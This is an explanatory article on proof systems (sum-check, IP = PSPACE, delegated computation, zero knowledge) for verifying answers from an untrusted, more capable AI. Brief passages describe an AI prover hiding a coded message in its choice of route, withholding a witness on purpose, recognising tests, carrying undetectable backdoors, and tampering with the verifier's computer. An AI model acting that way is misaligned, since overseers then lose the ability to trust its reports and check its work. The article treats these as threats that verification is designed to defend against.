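# Cryptographic protocols for getting trustworthy answers from an untrusted and more capable AI

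## Checking a claim you could not have found

In computer science, a proof system is a procedure for checking a claim made by someone you have no reason to trust. The checker may have far less computing power than the party making the claim. Researchers in cryptography and complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem takes) devised the main types between about 1985 and 1992, partly out of curiosity, according to *Verification in ML* (2026), Kolli and Anand's notes on a lecture by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. These systems now interest people who work on AI, because AI has begun to produce results that no human had found. The Straits Times article *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* gives the example of OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations that describe how fluids flow.

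Factoring is the standard example. Suppose someone far more capable than you gives you a 600-digit number and two 300-digit numbers that they say are its factors. You could not have found these factors yourself. The RSA cryptosystem, which protects much of the traffic on the internet, commonly relies on 617-digit numbers because nobody has publicly shown how to factor one. But you can check the claim by multiplying the two numbers together, which takes a laptop a tiny fraction of a second. A patient person could do it on paper with about 90,000 single-digit multiplications.

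Factoring records for smaller numbers show how much harder it is to find factors than to check them. In 2020 a French and American team factored a 250-digit number using 2,700 years of processor time, spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). In September 2026 Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored a 260-digit number, with AI coding agents helping to adapt the software. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that this took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, which cost about $414,000. Later that month Steve Weis, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to help factor a 270-digit number, which took about ten days on thousands of chips, The Straits Times reported. Anyone can check these results by multiplying the factors together, without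 having to trust the people or software that found them.

### Prover, verifier and witness

The *prover* is the powerful, untrusted party that makes a claim and tries to have it accepted. The *verifier* is the weaker, trusted party that checks the claim and accepts or rejects it. A *witness* is data that makes a claim easy to check. In this example, the witness is the two factors.

Even in this simple case, the verifier has to choose its check carefully. If it only multiplies the factors, a prover can pass by sending 1 and the original number. So the verifier also rejects 1 as a factor, and if the claim is that both factors are prime, it runs a fast primality test on each.

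Many claims, like this one, have short witnesses that can be checked quickly when the claims are true. Informally, complexity theorists call the class of such claims NP. The exact definition concerns sets of inputs. A set *L* is in NP if there is an efficient checking program *V* such that every *x* in *L* has some short witness *w* with *V*(*x*, *w*) = 1, while for every *x* outside *L*, all short *w* give *V*(*x*, *w*) = 0. "Short" and "efficient" mean that the length of *w* and the running time of *V* grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of *x*. Thaler (2022) observes in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that this definition captures the traditional written proof, which a reader checks line by line.

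A prover might claim, for instance, that two networks of 20 points each are the same network with the points relabelled. A blind search might have to try up to about 2.4 quintillion relabellings, but if the prover sends the right one, the verifier only has to compare 190 pairs of points. Another witness is a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. Every other claim in NP translates efficiently into a claim that some map has such a trip, so theorists call the round-trip problem NP-complete.

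Nobody has proved that finding a witness is ever much harder than checking one. This is the P versus NP problem. If a fast program could settle every claim in NP, a weak verifier would not need a prover for these claims. Goldreich (2008) says in *Probabilistic Proof Systems* that most of the results in his survey are interesting only if no such program exists.

### Completeness and soundness

*Completeness* means the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover. *Soundness* means that, whatever a cheating prover does, the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a small stated probability. A useful check needs both, because a verifier could be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything.

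For factors, the probability of error is zero. In many other systems the verifier tosses coins to decide what to check, and an unlucky toss can let a false claim through. Goldreich's definition allows a false claim to pass a single run with probability up to 1/2. The verifier can repeat the procedure with fresh coins, and the chance that a false claim survives *k* runs is at most 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>. Forty runs bring it below one in a trillion.

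Completeness concerns only the honest prover, which follows the instructions, while soundness must hold whatever strategy a prover uses. Goldreich traces this to a "distrustful attitude" that underlies any proof system, since a verifier that trusted the prover would need no proof. The main attraction for AI is that nobody has to establish beforehand whether the system is honest.

*Statistical soundness* holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. *Computational soundness* holds only against provers that cannot solve some problem that cryptographers assume to be hard, and a proof system with only computational soundness is called an *argument*. In an argument, convincing "proofs" of false claims can exist, but finding one takes exorbitant computing power, as Thaler explains. Cryptographers accept this because arguments can need much less communication. But a prover smarter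 than every cryptographer might solve the problem they assumed to be hard, and computational soundness would then fail, perhaps without anyone noticing, while statistical soundness would still hold.

Beliefs about which problems are hard do change. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on encryption based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers had expected this encryption to withstand even quantum computers. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, quoted in The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026), wrote that the attack seemed to have come entirely from prompting Claude. One independent reviewer told NPR, in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that the result was theoretically surprising. The attack is useless in practice because it would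 need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

### Hash functions, commitments and oracles

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Anyone can compute it, but cryptographers assume that nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the data, or find two inputs that give the same string. The standard function SHA3-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The string for "abc" begins 3a985da7, and changing a single letter gives an unrelated string.

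A *commitment* is a short value that fixes hidden data so that the owner cannot change the data later, like a prediction in a sealed envelope. Kolli and Anand say that a commitment must reveal nothing about the data before it is opened (hiding), and that the owner must not be able to open it to two different values (binding). A hash function is a simple way to make one. Kobeissi did roughly this when he posted the SHA3-256 hash of the Anthropic paper's title before the paper appeared. The security researcher Michael Debono then posted a possible title, and The Block computed its hash and found that it matched the one Kobeissi had posted.

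Because of the hash, Kobeissi could not have switched to another title afterwards. The hash hid the title less well, because anyone with a guess could hash it and check for a match. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the data before hashing and keep that string secret until the data is revealed. Guessing the title correctly is then not enough to produce a match.

An *oracle* is a black box that you can query but not inspect. An example is a telephone directory that only lets you look up a number by name. To find out whose number you have, you might need to try a million names, but if someone tells you the name, you can confirm it with one query. The name is then a witness that the verifier checks with the oracle's help. Theorists use oracles to represent a database or human judgement when they want to count how often a procedure consults it without modelling how it works.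 A customer who can query a company's AI model but cannot see its internals has the same sort of access.

### Three questions about an answer

If a sound verifier accepts a claim, we can trust that the claim is true, but we still don't know what else the message carries or whether the claim is the one we needed.

Suppose a dairy asks a powerful planner for a round trip that visits each of its 40 towns exactly once, using only the roads on a given map. The planner sends a route, and a clerk confirms in a few minutes that the planner's claim is true and the route meets these requirements. But if the map allows a million such routes, the planner can use its choice of route to spell any four-letter word to an accomplice who knows the code and watches the trucks. The trucks also reach the last town on the third day, after the milk has spoiled, because the claim did not include delivery times.

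The contents of a message can harm either the prover or the verifier. In Thaler's example, Alice publishes the hash of a password and later shows Bob that she is the same person by sending him the password. The check works, but Bob can impersonate her from then on. Sending the factors of an RSA number creates a similar problem, since anyone who has them can work out the private key. When the prover is an AI, the greater worry is often that a correct answer will harm the people who use it. If there are many correct answers, the prover can choose a harmful one.

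The person who writes down a claim has to choose the right one, because no amount of computing power on either side can fix a bad choice. A company could in principle prove that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data and obtained exactly this model. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) warn in their course slides, *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, that this does not necessarily make the model accurate, robust, fair or aligned (inclined to do what people want). Kobeissi's hash has the same limitation on a small scale, since the match confirmed a paper's title but not that its result was correct.

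### Trusting the prover instead

People usually accept claims because of who makes them, without checking. This worked poorly on the last weekend of November 2026, when a rumour spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, which uses 617-digit numbers. Elon Musk wrote that he had "heard this from a few people", and the German cybersecurity agency began a review, as The Straits Times reported in *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026). No laboratory had claimed the result, and the Anthropic work behind the speculation turned out to concern lattices. While the rumour lasted, outsiders could only weigh one person's word against another's. A laboratory that could break RSA-2048 could have proved it by publishing the factors of one well-known challenge number.

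A record of past accuracy is better evidence than hearsay, but it only describes an average. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan give the example of a model that scores 99% on a medical benchmark. That score does not establish that the model's diagnosis of a particular patient is right, and it is even weaker evidence if the model can tell a test from real use.

A theorem in the same slides limits what a verifier can learn by inspecting the prover. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a neural network to sort inputs into two classes can plant a backdoor in it. With a secret key, the trainer can alter any input very slightly so that the network gives the opposite answer, and no efficient test that only queries the network can distinguish it from an honest one. For some restricted types of network, this remains true even when the inspector can see the internals. Inspection is still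 useful, since many faults are not the work of a skilled adversary. But when the builder may be both competent and hostile, an inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. A witness avoids this problem, because the verifier can check that two numbers multiply to the right product no matter what produced them.

A verifier learns much less by rejecting than by accepting. As Kolli and Anand point out, rejection means only that the verifier was not convinced. If the two 300-digit numbers have the wrong product, the 600-digit number may still have factors. The prover may have made a mistake, been unable to find them, or failed on purpose. The last possibility matters with an AI prover, which could withhold a witness it has. Someone who asks an AI system for a flaw in a bank's software and gets back nothing valid has not learned that the software is safe.

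To learn that a claim is false, the verifier needs a proof of the opposite claim, which can be much harder to supply. A relabelling proves that two networks are the same, but there is no obvious short proof that they differ, since the prover would apparently have to rule out every one of those 2.4 quintillion relabellings. Nobody knows how to prove in general that two networks differ with a single short message, but a verifier that can ask questions and toss coins can check such claims too.

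## Interactive proofs

Computer scientists call a network of points and links a *graph*. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if one is the other with its points relabelled. A prover who claims that two graphs are not isomorphic can support the claim by passing a blind test. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the graphs are not isomorphic, but any prover has to guess if they are.

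Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, credit this test to Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson. Call the graphs *G*<sub>0</sub> and *G*<sub>1</sub>. A round goes as follows:

1. The verifier tosses a coin to choose *G*<sub>0</sub> or *G*<sub>1</sub>, relabels the points of that graph at random and sends the result, *H*.
2. The prover replies 0 or 1, to say which graph *H* came from.
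3. If the reply is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim. If it is right, the verifier starts another round with fresh coin tosses, and it accepts after *k* correct replies.

Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is a pair of separate triangles. Each has six points and six links, and every point has two links, so counting points and links does not distinguish them. The verifier sends a shuffled list of links, such as 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5 and 5–2. The prover sees that the points form two separate groups of three and answers that this is the pair of triangles. The verifier could see this too with only six points, but with thousands it might not know how to tell the graphs apart. It would still be able to check the reply, because it only has to compare it with its own coin flip.

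Now suppose the prover is lying, and both graphs are hexagons with different labels. Every shuffled hexagon is equally likely to have come from either one. If *G*<sub>1</sub> = σ(*G*<sub>0</sub>) for some relabelling σ, then applying a random relabelling γ to *G*<sub>1</sub> is the same as applying γσ to *G*<sub>0</sub>, and γσ has the same distribution as γ. So *H* contains no information about the coin, and even a prover with unlimited computing power guesses the coin correctly with probability 1/2. It passes *k* rounds with probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.

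In *Interactive Proofs for LLM answer verification*, Paradise gives an example of an interactive proof that uses no mathematics. Alice wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that a page is red at one end and green at the other. Out of her sight, Bob tosses a coin to decide whether to turn the page upside down or leave it as it was, then shows it to her. If Alice can tell him whether he turned it each time they repeat this, he can be confident that the page has two colours, although he still cannot tell them apart.

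Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined an *interactive proof system* as a conversation between a prover, which may have unlimited computing power, and a verifier, which tosses coins and runs in polynomial time. Polynomial time is the formal meaning of "efficient" in the definition of NP. They point out that the verifier only has to trust its own coins.

The verifier's random coins are essential because without them the prover could work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation as an ordinary witness.

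The same blind test works for some claims about numbers. When you divide a square by 7, the remainder is always 1, 2 or 4 (unless 7 divides the square exactly). To test the claim that 3 is not the remainder of any square, the verifier picks a random *z* that is not a multiple of 7 and sends the remainder of either *z*² or 3*z*². The first is always 1, 2 or 4 and the second is always 3, 5 or 6, so an honest prover can tell which it received. If a liar made the same claim about 2, which is the remainder of 3² = 9, then *z*² and 2*z*² would both give 1, 2 and 4 equally often, and the liar would have to guess. Anyone can list the remainders of squares for 7, but the test is useful when the divisor is a product of two huge primes that the verifier cannot find.

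### Catching a false sum

These blind tests rely on a symmetry that few problems have. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) presents a method that works for many more problems. Its simplest form, the *sum-check protocol*, lets a verifier check a sum with too many terms to add up.

The protocol uses arithmetic in a finite *field*. One example is the whole numbers from 0 to 100, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by 101, so 60 + 50 = 9. Because 101 is prime, you can also divide by any number except 0.

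If each variable is either 0 or 1, the polynomial *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> has the values 0, 0, 1 and 2, which sum to 3. A verifier could easily add these up, but with 100 variables there would be 2<sup>100</sup> terms, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

The prover begins by stating the sum. The verifier then asks for a partial sum, which adds the values of *f* at *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1 but leaves *x*<sub>1</sub> as an unknown *X*. The true answer is *f*(*X*, 0) + *f*(*X*, 1) = *X* + 2*X* = 3*X*. Its values at *X* = 0 and *X* = 1 should add up to the stated sum, and they do, since 0 + 3 = 3.

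Now suppose the prover claims the sum is 4. It cannot send 3*X*, because the verifier would see that 0 + 3 is not 4. It has to send a false polynomial, such as the constant 2, which passes because 2 + 2 = 4. The verifier then picks a random point *r*<sub>1</sub> from the field's 101 numbers and asks the prover to justify the value of its polynomial there. The false polynomial agrees with the true one only if 3*r*<sub>1</sub> = 2, which happens only at *r*<sub>1</sub> = 68, since 3 × 68 = 204, which is 2 more than twice 101. At each of the other 100 points, the prover has to defend another false claim, about a sum with one variable fewer.

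Here is how the protocol runs if the verifier happens to choose *r*<sub>1</sub> = 10 and then *r*<sub>2</sub> = 7:

| Step | Honest prover | Lying prover |
|---|---|---|
| States the sum | 3 | 4 |
| Sends a first polynomial | 3*X* | 2 |
| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Value at *r*<sub>1</sub> = 10, which the prover must now justify | 30 | 2 |
| Sends a second polynomial, supposedly *f*(10, *X*) | 10 + 10*X* | 1 |
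| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Value at *r*<sub>2</sub> = 7 | 80 | 1 |
| Verifier computes *f*(10, 7) itself | 80, so it accepts | 80, so it rejects |

The prover cannot do much better by choosing its lies more carefully. Since *f* contains no squares, the true polynomial in each round is a straight line, and the verifier rejects anything else. Two different lines cross at most once, so a false line agrees with the true one at no more than one of the 101 points. The chance that the lie escapes is therefore at most 1/101 in each round, and at most 2/101 overall, or about 2%. (The exact figure for the best possible liar is 201/10,201, which is slightly less, because the two lucky events can overlap.)

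The general principle is the *Schwartz–Zippel lemma*. Let *g* be a polynomial in *m* variables over a field *F*, not identically zero, with total degree at most *d*. If you choose each variable independently and uniformly at random from a finite set *S* of field elements, then *g* equals 0 with probability at most *d*/|*S*|, where |*S*| is the number of elements in *S*. With one variable, this is the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots. Applying the lemma to the difference between two distinct polynomials of low degree over a large field shows that they disagree at almost every point.

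For a polynomial with *v* variables and degree at most *d* in each, sum-check takes *v* rounds, and the verifier accepts a false sum with probability at most *vd*/|*F*|. A large enough field makes this probability as small as the verifier likes. With 100 variables, degree 3 and a field of about 2<sup>128</sup> elements, it is less than one in 10<sup>36</sup>. The prover sends about 400 numbers, and the verifier evaluates the original polynomial once.

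### From logic to polynomials

Sum-check becomes much more useful once we turn logical formulas into polynomials. We write 1 for true and 0 for false, then replace "*x* and *y*" with *xy*, "not *x*" with 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" with 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). For example, "(*x*<sub>1</sub> or *x*<sub>2</sub>) and not *x*<sub>3</sub>" becomes (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *x*<sub>3</sub>). This polynomial equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Its sum over all eight settings of the variables is therefore 3, the number of settings that make the formula true.

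A prover can use sum-check to prove how many solutions a formula has, or that it has none. Nobody knows how to prove either in general with a short witness. For a formula with *n* variables, the field needs more than 2<sup>*n*</sup> elements so that a large count cannot wrap around to 0.

The polynomial can also be evaluated at numbers that are not truth values. For example, it equals 23 at *x*<sub>1</sub> = 5, *x*<sub>2</sub> = 7 and *x*<sub>3</sub> = 2. These extra points give the verifier its advantage. Suppose a formula with 100 variables has exactly one solution, and the prover claims that it has none. A verifier that tried a trillion random settings would find the solution with probability less than one in 10<sup>18</sup>. But if two formulas differ at even one setting, their polynomials differ at almost every point of a large enough field, so the verifier in sum-check is almost certain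 to detect the false claim.

This result surprised the field because, according to Lund and colleagues, theorists had generally believed that interactive proofs could establish little more than ordinary witnesses could. Fortnow and Michael Sipser had even constructed an oracle relative to which some claims that no solution exists have no interactive proof. The new method avoids that obstacle because the prover and verifier work with the formula itself instead of treating it as a black box.

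According to *IP = PSPACE*, lecture notes from Boston University, the breakthrough came within a month in 1989. On November 27, Noam Nisan had a proof system for a hard counting problem, but it needed several provers. By December 13, Nisan, Carsten Lund, Fortnow and Howard Karloff had a system that needed only one. On December 26, Adi Shamir extended the method to a larger class of problems called PSPACE.

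PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle using an amount of memory polynomial in the input's length, though it may take exponential time. IP is the class of claims that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. Shamir's *IP = PSPACE* (1992) proved that the two classes are the same.

Games illustrate how much PSPACE contains. If a game lasts 40 moves, with ten choices at each, a computer may have to examine 10<sup>40</sup> lines of play to find out whether the first player can force a win. But it can examine them one at a time and reuse the same memory. In the standard example, described by Lyuu (2007), two players take turns setting the variables of a formula, and one of them tries to make it true. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed in 1973 that this game is PSPACE-complete, so every other question in PSPACE can be translated efficiently into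 a question about who wins it. The claim that a defence withstands every possible sequence of 40 attacks, in an exactly specified model, has the same form as the claim that a player can force a win. PSPACE also contains all of NP, the negation of every claim in NP, and exact counts of witnesses.

To prove who wins, the prover and verifier turn the players' choices into arithmetic. "There is an *x*" becomes a sum over *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, and "for every *x*" becomes a product. The claim is true if the result is not 0. For example, the polynomial *x* + *y* − 2*xy* equals 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. "For every *x* there is a *y* that differs from it" gives (0 + 1) × (1 + 0) = 1, so it is true. "There is a *y* that differs from every *x*" gives (0 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 0, so it is false.

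The verifier then proceeds much as in sum-check, except that it multiplies the values at 0 and 1 wherever the claim has "for every". But each product can double the polynomial's degree, so after 50 of them the prover might have to send a polynomial with about 10<sup>15</sup> coefficients.

The Boston University notes explain how to keep the polynomial's degree low. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, you can replace every power of *x* with *x* itself without changing the polynomial's value when the variables are all 0 or 1. The protocol adds steps that make this replacement before the degree can grow, and the verifier checks each of these steps at a random point too. With 100 variables, this increases the number of rounds from 100 to about 5,150.

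No protocol with a single prover can go beyond PSPACE. A computer could explore the tree of all possible conversations in the protocol, one branch at a time, and calculate the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier. This could take a very long time, but it needs little memory, so any problem the protocol can decide is in PSPACE.

If a question is in PSPACE, so is its opposite. Kolli and Anand note that the prover can therefore prove either answer. A verifier can ask whether a program has a precisely defined flaw and demand a proof of the answer, whether it is yes or no. With ordinary witnesses, the verifier could only demand a proof of yes.

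### Provers that can do the work

These protocols are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but completeness may require a prover that powerful. To prove how many solutions a formula with 100 variables has, the obvious honest prover adds up about 2<sup>100</sup> values, which would take around 40,000 years at a billion billion additions a second. An AI far more capable than any human could still be unable to do this, and the verifier would then never accept its claim, even if it were true.

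Using the same protocols on easier problems does not solve this. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, note that the honest prover in earlier protocols takes more than polynomial time even for some questions that an ordinary program can answer quickly. They wanted a *doubly efficient* proof system, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

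For some problems, the verifier can easily check the prover's answer. Much of the work of running an AI model is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns by the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications of entries. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much quicker way to check the result. To check that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, the verifier picks a random column of numbers *x* and compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*, which takes only 300 million multiplications. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a wrong answer over a field *F* passes with probability at most 1/|*F*|. The prover does no extra work, since it only sends its answer.

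In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published a doubly efficient protocol for a much wider range of computations. One of their motivating examples was SETI@home, a project that used volunteers' computers to search recordings of radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A malicious volunteer could report that a recording contained nothing of interest without searching it.

Their protocol treats a computation as a circuit made of layers. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below, with the input at the bottom and the answer at the top. The numbers in each layer define a polynomial of low degree that takes those values at certain points and can also be evaluated everywhere else. The verifier works down from the answer:

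1. The prover states the output, and the verifier picks a random point on the output layer's polynomial. The stated output determines what the value there should be.
2. This value is a weighted sum over the gates in the layer, and each gate depends on two values in the layer below. The prover and verifier run sum-check on this sum, which leaves the prover with claims about the lower layer's polynomial at two points.
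3. To merge these into one claim, the prover sends the polynomial's values along the line through the two points. The verifier checks that they match both claims, and then picks a random point on the line.
4. They repeat this for each layer until they reach the input, where the verifier computes the polynomial's value itself.

A false claim about one layer almost always leads to a false claim about the layer below. A liar therefore ends up making a false claim about the input, which the verifier can check because it already has the input. The merging in step 3 uses the technique Lund and colleagues had developed for their own protocol. The verifier never sees most of the intermediate results and only has to remember the current claim.

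For an input of length *n* and a circuit with *S* gates and *d* layers, the prover's time is polynomial in *S*. The verifier's time is *n* times a polynomial in *d* and log *S*, so a circuit with a thousand times as many gates and the same number of layers takes only a little longer to verify. Under the basic theorem, a cheating prover can succeed with probability up to 1/2, and repeating the protocol lowers that probability. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum credit Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler with the first implementation, in 2012. Later refinements reduced the prover's time to a constant multiple of *S* for many computations.

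The verifier saves the most time when the circuit has few layers. Adding a million numbers takes only 20 layers, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. But if a computation has a million steps and each depends on the previous one, the circuit has about a million layers, and the verifier may save no time.

The circuit also needs a short description, because the verifier doesn't have time to read every gate. Without one, the verifier can do the slow part of its work before it knows the input. This preparation takes time at least proportional to the size of the circuit, and the verifier can use the results for only one proof, because reusing them would break soundness.

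### What the guarantee needs

The soundness of these protocols depends on mathematical facts, such as that two distinct lines cross at most once. It doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve, so it holds however intelligent the prover is.

The claim must be exact. At the end of sum-check, the verifier has to find the value of *f* at a point such as (10, 7), so *f* must be defined at such points. "This circuit outputs 1 on this input" translates into a suitable polynomial. Someone would have to state exactly what "safe" means before "this bridge is safe" could be translated too. The method fails when a claim depends on human judgement, which is not defined at points such as (10, 7).

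The prover also must not be able to predict the verifier's random choices. In the graph test, it must never see the coin, or it could repeat the result. In sum-check, the verifier announces each random point, but only after the prover has sent its polynomial. Suppose the prover that falsely claimed a sum of 4 knew in advance that *r*<sub>1</sub> would be 10. It could send 59 + 88*X*. The values at 0 and 1 are 59 and 147, which add to 206, or 4 in the field. At *X* = 10 the polynomial equals 30, as the true one does. The prover could then answer honestly for the remaining rounds, and the verifier would be certain to accept the false sum.

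An interactive proof can work without keeping the verifier's coin tosses secret, as long as the prover can't predict them. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff report a proof by Shafi Goldwasser and Sipser that every claim with an interactive proof also has one in which the prover sees each coin toss as soon as it happens. The graph test would fail under those rules, but a different protocol can replace it.

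The security of an interactive proof depends partly on where the verifier's randomness comes from. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by applying a formula to a short secret seed. A prover with enough computing power might work out the seed from the first few questions and predict the rest. A verifier that uses such numbers therefore assumes that predicting them is too hard for the prover, and interactive proofs were supposed to avoid assumptions of this kind. Randomness from a physical process, such as electronic noise, doesn't have this weakness.

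Finally, the verifier has to run the right program. Suppose a programmer left out the check that each polynomial in the example is a straight line. The liar could then send a polynomial of degree 100 that equals 3*X* everywhere except at *X* = 1, where it equals 4. The values at 0 and 1 would add up to 4, and the verifier could catch the lie only if its random point was 1. This omission would raise the liar's chance of success from about 2% to about 99%. A sum-check verifier is short enough for people to inspect closely, but inspecting the program would not stop an AI from tampering with the computer that runs it.

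Someone who only reads a transcript of the conversation has much less reason to believe the claim than the verifier did, because the reader cannot tell whether the verifier chose its questions at random or agreed on them with the prover beforehand. The prover can avoid the conversation by generating the questions with a hash function, but then soundness depends on a hardness assumption again.

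## Zero knowledge and whom it protects

A proof system is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier could have written the whole conversation with the prover by itself. The verifier therefore learns nothing from the prover except that the claim is true. Anyone could have made up the transcript, so it can't convince an outsider.

Sending an ordinary witness is not zero-knowledge. For example, a prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending a relabelling that turns one into the other, but the verifier then learns the relabelling. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that the prover can convince the verifier without revealing it.

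### Proving that two graphs match

Suppose the prover knows a relabelling σ that turns *G*<sub>0</sub> into *G*<sub>1</sub> and wants to keep it secret. A round goes as follows:

1. The prover chooses a random relabelling γ, applies it to *G*<sub>0</sub> and sends the result, *H*.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks how to turn either *G*<sub>0</sub> or *G*<sub>1</sub> into *H*.
3. If the verifier asked about *G*<sub>0</sub>, the prover sends γ. If it asked about *G*<sub>1</sub>, the prover sends γσ<sup>−1</sup>, which undoes σ and then applies γ.
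4. The verifier applies the relabelling it received and rejects unless the result is *H*.

For example, let *G*<sub>0</sub> be the line 1–2–3–4 and *G*<sub>1</sub> the line 2–4–1–3, and suppose the prover sends the line 3–1–4–2. Replacing 1, 2, 3, 4 with 3, 1, 4, 2 turns *G*<sub>0</sub> into this line, and replacing them with 4, 3, 2, 1 does the same for *G*<sub>1</sub>. Either answer alone is a random shuffle. But anyone who had both could combine them to get from *G*<sub>0</sub> to *G*<sub>1</sub>, so the prover needs a new *H* for every round, as Kolli and Anand point out.

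If the graphs are not isomorphic, *H* cannot be a copy of both, so at least one of the two questions has no correct answer. A lying prover therefore passes each round with probability at most 1/2, however powerful it is, and further rounds lower its chances as before.

### The simulator

The verifier's *view* consists of the claim, its own coin tosses and the messages it receives. A proof system is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient verifier *V*\*, there is an efficient program *M*, called the *simulator*, that imitates *V*\*'s views without access to the prover or the witness. This means that, for every true claim *x*, no efficient test can distinguish the views *M* produces from those *V*\* gets by talking to the honest prover.

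In the graph protocol, the simulator first guesses which graph the verifier will ask about, then shuffles that graph to make *H* and shows *H* to the verifier's program. If the guess was right, the simulator already has the answer and records the round. If not, it resets the verifier's program to an earlier state and tries again. When the graphs are isomorphic, *H* gives no information about the guess, so the guess is right half the time, however the verifier chooses its questions. The simulator therefore needs two tries per round on average, or about 80 for forty rounds.

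A lying prover cannot use this trick because it cannot reset a real verifier, so a simulator can exist without making the protocol unsound.

The definition covers every efficient verifier because a cheating one may learn more than an honest one. In the blind test for graphs that are not isomorphic, an honest verifier learns only the result of its own coin toss. But MIT's *Lecture 11* points out that a cheating verifier could send a graph *H* that it did not make from either of the two graphs, and find out which one *H* is isomorphic to. To prevent this, the prover can refuse to answer until the verifier has proved, in zero knowledge, that it knows how to make *H* from one of the two graphs.

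A zero-knowledge protocol does not stop the verifier from finding the secret by other means. To match two graphs with *n* points by relabelling, the fastest general method with a proven bound takes *n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup> steps, according to *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026). This grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. But many particular pairs of graphs are easy to match, and if the verifier can find the relabelling itself, the protocol has no secret to protect.

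### Perfect and computational zero knowledge

The graph protocol has *perfect* zero knowledge, meaning the simulated views have exactly the same probability distribution as the real ones. Even a verifier with unlimited computing power can't learn anything extra from the transcript. In *computational* zero knowledge, the two distributions may differ, but no efficient test can detect the difference.

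Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved that every claim in NP has a computational zero-knowledge proof if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Kolli and Anand describe a protocol for the round-trip problem, which is enough to cover every claim in NP because that problem is NP-complete.

Suppose the prover knows a round trip through 40 towns. It shuffles the names of the towns and, for each of the 780 pairs, commits to whether a road joins them. The verifier then tosses a coin to decide whether the prover must open every commitment and reveal the shuffle, which shows that it used the real map, or open only the 40 commitments along the trip. If no round trip exists, the prover can satisfy at most one of these requests.

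The simulator again guesses the request in advance. If the guess is that the verifier will ask for the trip, the simulator commits to a fake map that contains a random round trip and no other roads. The fake differs from the real map only inside the 740 commitments that stay closed, so the secret is as safe as those commitments. A verifier that kept the transcript and broke those commitments years later could reconstruct the shuffled map, match it to the real one and read off the trip.

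No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. A commitment that hides the data perfectly must be consistent with more than one value, so an owner with unlimited computing power could open it to any of them. A protocol's designer therefore has to choose which party to protect unconditionally. When the prover is a more capable AI, perfect binding is the safer choice, because a prover that breaks the cryptography still cannot change its commitments.

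### Knowing a witness

A proof that a witness exists is sometimes worthless. For example, everyone already knows that a bank's RSA modulus has two prime factors, but the bank would need to know if someone else had found them. A *proof of knowledge* establishes that the prover knows a witness, which in this example is the pair of factors.

The formal definition uses an *extractor*, a program that can run the prover repeatedly from the same saved state and send it different challenges each time. A protocol is a proof of knowledge if the extractor can get a witness from any prover that convinces the verifier with non-negligible probability ε, in expected time polynomial in the length of the claim and 1/ε. "Knowing" a witness therefore means that an efficient procedure could extract it from the prover's program.

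In the graph protocol, the extractor saves the prover's state just after the prover sends *H*. It asks how to turn *G*<sub>0</sub> into *H*, restores the saved state, asks the same about *G*<sub>1</sub>, and combines the answers to get σ. A real verifier cannot restore the prover's state, so it never gets both answers for the same *H*.

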